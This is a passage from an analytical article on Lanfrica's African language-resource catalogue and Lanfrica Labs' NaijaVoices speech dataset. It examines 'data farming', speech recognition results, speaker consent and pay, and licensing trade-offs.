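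Setaka and Trollip work at SADiLaR, a South African centre that runs its own repository of language resources. They consider it complementary to Lanfrica, since SADiLaR stores many of its resources and focuses on South African languages, while Lanfrica links to resources from the whole continent. They also warn that out-of-date metadata can make a resource impossible to obtain. In an example they give from their own repository, the entry for a pronunciation dictionary had no file to download, and the contact's email address no longer worked. Lanfrica is more exposed to this problem because the resources it links to are on other people's sites. Its planned link tests would catch a dead page, but probably not a dead email address or a dataset with missing files.

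Lanfrica also has plenty of competition. SADiLaR keeps an index of South African resources that includes items it can't distribute itself. GIZ's *Africa-relevant open datasets* (2025) analyses 180 datasets from general platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. A dataset that is already on Hugging Face with its language correctly labelled gains less from another listing. Lanfrica is probably most useful for resources like the Ibibio spreadsheet, which are open to anyone but are stored where few people would look.

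AI search may reduce the need for a catalogue. Tan and Duan's work is an early sign of this, since a language model did much of the sorting a person would otherwise have done. But their method finds only datasets that appear in research papers, so it could easily miss a spreadsheet that nobody has cited. AI tools could also search Lanfrica's records, which would keep the catalogue useful even if fewer people visited it.

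A catalogue can't help where there is no data to find. African AI may have many resources overall, as Emezue suggested when he spoke of "so much abundance" in his 2025 seminar, and still have very few for most languages. *On the missing data layer and a potential solution* (2026) similarly argues that Latin America's datasets are scattered with no shared index, but that even a perfect index would leave the region with far too little data.

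### From a list of datasets to Lanfrica Labs

Lanfrica began with datasets and planned to add papers next. According to Emezue's website, Lanfrica passed 1,000 African AI resources in 2022. By November 2025 it covered datasets, papers and models, and aimed to provide information for policymakers. The catalogue now appears to be called Lanfrica Records, which is also the name of an account on the company's Hugging Face page.

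Lanfrica Talks is a series of presentations and podcasts, with 34 podcast episodes listed. Many guests discuss their own work on African languages, such as speech recognition or sign language translation. Others talk about tuberculosis, careers in AI or, in Yoshua Bengio's case, AI and democracy. The series also helps people discover projects, because listeners hear about them from the people behind them.

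It is unclear who has paid for Lanfrica since 2022, or how many people work there. Lanfrica's Hugging Face page names only Emezue and Colette Muiruri as members, and they may not be the whole team. The page also has one dataset, for Nigerian sign language, so Lanfrica does occasionally host data.

By 2025 Emezue was representing Lanfrica Labs, which has moved further into providing data. The *NaijaVoices (Lanfrica Labs)* page on Mozilla Data Collective, Mozilla's data-sharing platform, lists six datasets, including recordings in Tyap and Gbagyi, folktales in Ekpeye, and everyday conversations in Ibọnọ and Obolo. All five are Nigerian languages with far less data than Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba.

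## Data farming, the NaijaVoices dataset and community control of data

Lanfrica Labs now provides data as well as listing other people's, so it has to decide who may use the data it provides and on what terms. Emezue argued years earlier that the communities who supply data should make these decisions.

### The argument for community control

Data governance means the rules on who decides how others may use data, and on what terms. Emezue told AIhub in July 2022 that he was passionate about it and that Masakhane discussed it often. His argument had roughly five steps:

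1. Members of a language community contribute text or recordings.
2. Someone publishes the data "in the name of public domain", so anyone can use it.
3. A large technology company trains a model on it and releases a product.
4. The community has to pay for a product that relies on its own data.
5. The community should therefore govern how others use its data.

He said this was already happening and would continue. As an example of resistance, he mentioned a Māori language community that had refused to open-source its work for this reason. He said he liked seeing small communities take decisive action.

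Open licences plainly allow what the first three steps describe, but the last two are more debatable. A company that builds a speech recogniser adds engineering and computing power, and speakers who pay for it may get something they didn't have before. The argument is stronger as a complaint about bargaining power, because once a community has released its data openly, it can't ask for a share of the profits or object to a particular use.

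It is also unclear who should speak for a community. Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba each have at least 30 million native speakers, according to the speech translation benchmark paper *NaijaS2ST* (2026). No organisation can consult them all, so a small group has to decide on their behalf.

Emezue proposes "data farming", a term coined at Lanfrica. He explained it in *“Data Farming” in the Global South*, an essay published in January 2024 on Zindi, a data science platform. The people who provide data should have a part in developing the technology, and the benefits should reach their communities "in one way or another". The second requirement is so loose that almost any useful app would meet it. Emezue wants data holders to share voluntarily with both researchers and businesses, and he recognises that many hold back because they fear exploitation.

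He contrasts data farming with data mining, by which he means taking data from a community and giving nothing back. The contrast is slightly misleading, because copying a recording doesn't use it up, though the community can lose control of it. Data farming also differs from open data, which is defined by the terms of reuse and not by how the collectors treated their speakers. Paid data collection gives speakers a fee but often no say in how their data is used. A single project could still involve its speakers, pay them and release the data openly.

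### Making NaijaVoices

*The NaijaVoices Dataset* (Emezue, Awobade and colleagues, 2025) presents the project as data farming in practice. The dataset has 1,838.54 hours of speech from 5,455 people, with just over 600 hours each in Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba. The paper compares it with eight earlier datasets, which together have about 295 hours in these languages. Lacuna Fund (2025), which paid for NaijaVoices, described it as the largest African speech dataset with multiple speakers at the time of its release.

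The team began by creating new text, because most online text in African languages is biblical or translated from Western sources. It recruited 144 writers, 48 for each language. Each wrote 4,800 sentences, 48 on each of 100 themes. For a theme on traditional counting systems, the writers consulted elders in their communities. Two reviewers checked each batch, and the writers corrected any errors. Three language supervisors helped with harder cases, such as words with no established translation. The writers produced about 645,000 different sentences.

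Earlier projects had tended either to supervise a few speakers closely in a recording booth or to reach many people through an app and leave them to work out the instructions alone. NaijaVoices hired facilitators who knew their communities and trained them in recording, research ethics and informed consent. The facilitators found volunteers, whom the project calls voice donors, and explained how the project would use the recordings. They then guided the donors through an app and made sure they pronounced the words correctly. Other reviewers checked a random sample of the recordings from each facilitator's donors. In three months the team recorded more than 5,000 people from all of Nigeria's geopolitical zones.

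Most donors read 240 sentences each, or about 15 minutes of audio. Around 105 donors read at least 6,000 sentences each, to provide enough speech from a single speaker for text-to-speech. They made up about 2% of the donors but supplied almost a third of the audio.

The speed and scale are impressive, but the evidence on quality is mixed. About 65% of the recordings got the highest possible score on an automatic test for background noise, but according to the paper, this score can mean that a recording contains a lot of silence. The average Hausa recording lasts about three seconds, but the shortest lasts 0.06 seconds and the longest 22 minutes, so some faulty files probably got through. The recordings are of people reading aloud under supervision, which may not prepare a model well for ordinary conversation. Only 8.4% of the speakers were 30 or over.

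### Speech recognition results

Emezue and colleagues presented the dataset at Interspeech, a speech research conference, in Rotterdam in August 2025. They had fine-tuned several models on it and tested them on 3.34 hours of NaijaVoices recordings and on FLEURS, a multilingual test set. The table shows word error rates for some of the models, averaged over the three languages.

| Model | NaijaVoices test | FLEURS | Overall |
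|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, before fine-tuning | 285.59% | 165.34% | 225.47% |
| Whisper small, after fine-tuning | 44.26% | 64.60% | 54.43% |
| Whisper large, not fine-tuned | 105.14% | 116.46% | 110.80% |
| MMS 300M, before fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MMS 300M, after fine-tuning | 45.24% | 50.64% | 47.94% |
| MMS 1B, not fine-tuned | 63.37% | 41.23% | 52.30% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 75.86% improvement for Whisper small, which has 244 million parameters. Fine-tuning cut its word error rate from 225.47% to 54.43%. This is a large gain, but the model started from a very poor baseline of more than two errors for every word spoken. Whisper large is a more demanding comparison, and the fine-tuned small model still had about half its error rate.

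The 52.06% improvement for the smaller, 300M model from MMS, Meta's family of multilingual speech models, was measured from a starting error rate of 100%. That rate was to be expected, because the 300M model is a base model that normally needs fine-tuning before it can transcribe anything.

The larger MMS model is the most useful comparison because it could already transcribe all three languages. Without any training on NaijaVoices, it beat the fine-tuned 300M model on FLEURS in every language. The gap was small for Igbo (44.61% against 47.31%) and Yoruba (53.56% against 57.02%), but much larger for Hausa (25.51% against 47.58%). The 300M model had the better overall average only because it did much better on the NaijaVoices test.

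That test probably favoured the models trained on NaijaVoices. It included 20 speakers who were not in the training data, but the other test recordings came from the same pool as the training data. The project had also recorded each sentence more than once, and the authors don't report keeping the test sentences out of the training set, so a model may have learned many of them from another speaker.

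The results show that NaijaVoices is useful training data, since it took small models from failing completely to getting roughly half the words right. Emezue and his co-authors didn't test whether data farming produces better data than other methods, which they could have done by training the same model on an equal amount of speech from another source. It would also be useful to know how much the larger MMS model improves with NaijaVoices, but they lacked the computing power to fine-tune the large models.

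The paper also says that no voice technology fully supports any African language, citing a 2020 article. This was already doubtful in 2025, given how well the larger MMS model did in Hausa, and looks more outdated now. In July 2026 two companies partnered to offer speech-to-text and text-to-speech in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Amharic (Whitehead, 2026, *Cencori and Spitch Partner to Give African Developers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo*). In August the Nigerian company Intron added Igbo and Hausa voices and support for people who switch languages mid-sentence (Whitehead, 2026, *Intron's Sahara v2.5 Handles Mid-Sentence Language Switching*). Voice agents in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba followed in November (Whitehead, 2026, *AethexAI Adds 25+ African Languages to Voice Agents With Kora 2.0*).

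These are product announcements, so they are weak evidence of how well the systems work. The title of Whitehead's *South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages* (2026) suggests that problems with local accents and languages persist elsewhere on the continent. In 2022 Emezue told AIhub that he wanted to be able to talk to Google or Siri in his native language and have it get things done. The new products bring that goal closer but don't quite meet it, because they come from smaller companies.

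### Pay, consent and later use

Data farming is supposed to benefit the people who provide the data, but the NaijaVoices paper says little about what they received. It says that the team hired the facilitators, but not whether the writers or voice donors received any money. "Donor" suggests that the speakers were unpaid, though it may just be the project's name for them. Pay matters most for the people who read at least 6,000 sentences, which probably took each of them several days.

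The contributors got some credit, as the paper lists "The NaijaVoices Community" as its second author. African Next Voices, another project that records Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, is more explicit about money. According to NTU (2025), its team promises speakers informed consent as well as "fair compensation and clear data-rights terms".

A more serious gap is that the paper by Emezue and colleagues doesn't mention consent from parents or guardians. According to the paper, 25.7% of the speakers were aged 6 to 17, which would be about 1,400 children and teenagers. The facilitators explained the project and answered questions, and the team may have obtained parental consent without reporting it, since the conference paper is short. The published data includes only an ID, age range and gender for each speaker, but someone who knows a child could still recognise their voice.

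It is also unclear how much say the speakers have now. Under Lacuna Fund's *Intellectual Property Policy* (2023), the organisation that receives a grant owns the resulting dataset. The NaijaVoices paper and dataset pages don't specify who approves commercial use, whether speakers have a vote, or whether they can withdraw their recordings. A group from the community may well make these decisions, but on the published evidence, speakers have to trust NaijaVoices to act in their interests.

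The dataset's Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0) lets people copy and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and share any adapted version on the same terms. Before downloading it from Hugging Face, users must register with NaijaVoices in the membership tier that fits their use. NaijaVoices allows free use for research and offers commercial rights through these tiers. The dataset pages don't give prices or say whether any of the money goes to speakers. Paying speakers would be an obvious way to deliver the benefits that data farming promises.

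One version of the NaijaVoices dataset page gave the non-commercial licence in the text but listed CC BY-SA, which allows commercial use, in the metadata. Someone who filtered datasets by licence could easily have thought that commercial use was allowed.

### Open or restricted data

Open licences let people reuse data without asking permission. This matters for small African companies, which may not have the money to collect their own speech data or the time to negotiate for someone else's. A non-commercial licence restricts a startup in Lagos as much as a multinational, unless the owner gives the startup a waiver.

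Restrictions may also do little to stop the largest companies. Google worked with African organisations to create its own speech dataset, WAXAL, which includes Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. It is available under "a highly permissive license" (Siyavora and Diack, 2026, in *WAXAL*) and had grown to 27 languages by March 2026. *WAXAL* (2026), the paper on the dataset, reports about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech in 24 languages. NaijaVoices has more than that in three languages, so Google could still have good reason to want it.

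NaijaVoices' licence has not excluded researchers. *Voice of a Continent* (2025), which maps African speech technology, lists the dataset among its speech recognition data. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), on a dataset of Kenyan languages, cites the NaijaVoices paper. The restrictions probably fall mainly on businesses, but no published figures show how many have requested or received commercial rights.

The best argument for restricting data is that an owner can loosen a strict licence later but can't withdraw an open one from people who already have copies. Creative Commons acknowledges that its licences cannot prevent "extractive reuse" of open content. It adds that funders often require its most open terms, which leaves communities little room to set their own. Lacuna Fund prefers licences that allow commercial use, but its advisers can approve stricter ones case by case, for example to protect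 privacy or prevent harm. The NaijaVoices licence is stricter than the fund usually prefers, but neither the paper nor the fund's announcement explains why.

Google's *Introducing WAXAL* says that its African partners still own the data they collected. But an owner who has granted a permissive licence has little control over how others use the data.

CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* is a compromise that sets different terms for recipients in developing countries and those elsewhere. Recipients in developing countries can use and modify data without paying royalties, but they must share modified datasets on the same terms. This fits Emezue's argument better than a standard non-commercial licence, because his complaint is about large technology companies. NaijaVoices could get a similar result by giving small African companies cheap and quick waivers. Its restrictions seem reasonable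 if it does so, but otherwise they may hold back the local businesses most likely to serve these speakers.

Lanfrica could make exploitation easier, because its catalogue helps companies as well as researchers find data. Emezue replied to AIhub that the owner's licence still governs. That is legally correct, but the protection depends on the licence. If a funder required an open one, the owner has already given up most control. Even a strict licence is hard to enforce, because an outsider usually can't tell which recordings a company used to train a model. Still, hiding data is a poor defence, because a large company can afford to search for it, while a student or small startup may give up.

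### Recordings in smaller languages

From late November 2025, NaijaVoices also released much smaller datasets through Mozilla Data Collective, all under the same non-commercial licence. Besides the Ekpeye folktales, they are:

- Ibọnọ and Obolo: 11.3 hours of everyday speech from 20 adults, in *Everyday Interactions in Ibọnọ and Obolo Languages* (2025).
- Gbagyi: about 7 hours 52 minutes, in *Future-proofing Gbagyi* (2025).
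- Nupe: 2 hours 40 minutes from eight speakers with three different accents, in *Speech Data Collection for The Nupe Language*.
- Tyap: about 1.16 hours from ten speakers, with English translations, in *Atyap Afwan_* (2025).
- Ehugbo, a dialect of Igbo: one hour of Bible readings by six speakers, in *Ehugbo TTS* (2025).

These five together have about 24 hours of speech, just over 1% as much as the main NaijaVoices dataset. The two largest are each roughly the size of the dataset used to build the Fon recogniser, so they could support early experiments. The smaller ones are probably more useful for testing models or documenting the languages.

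The Ehugbo dataset came from a NaijaVoices micro-grants project, which seems closer to data farming than to hiring people to record sentences. The dataset's page lists Ukachi Agnes Eze-Mbey as curator, and the Nigeria Bible Translation Trust gave permission to use the text. NaijaVoices requires companies to obtain a waiver and forbids surveillance, political propaganda, resale and attempts to identify the speakers.

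It also bans voice cloning, although it offers the recordings for text-to-speech. The two uses could be hard to separate, because a synthetic voice trained on only six people may sound like one of them. The page also gives each speaker's gender and exact age, whereas the main dataset gives only an age range. In a small community, those details could identify someone.

NaijaVoices appears to have released more data in 2026. Emezue's Hugging Face profile shows that he published a dataset called voiceafrica-datasets under the NaijaVoices account, but doesn't describe its contents or terms of use.
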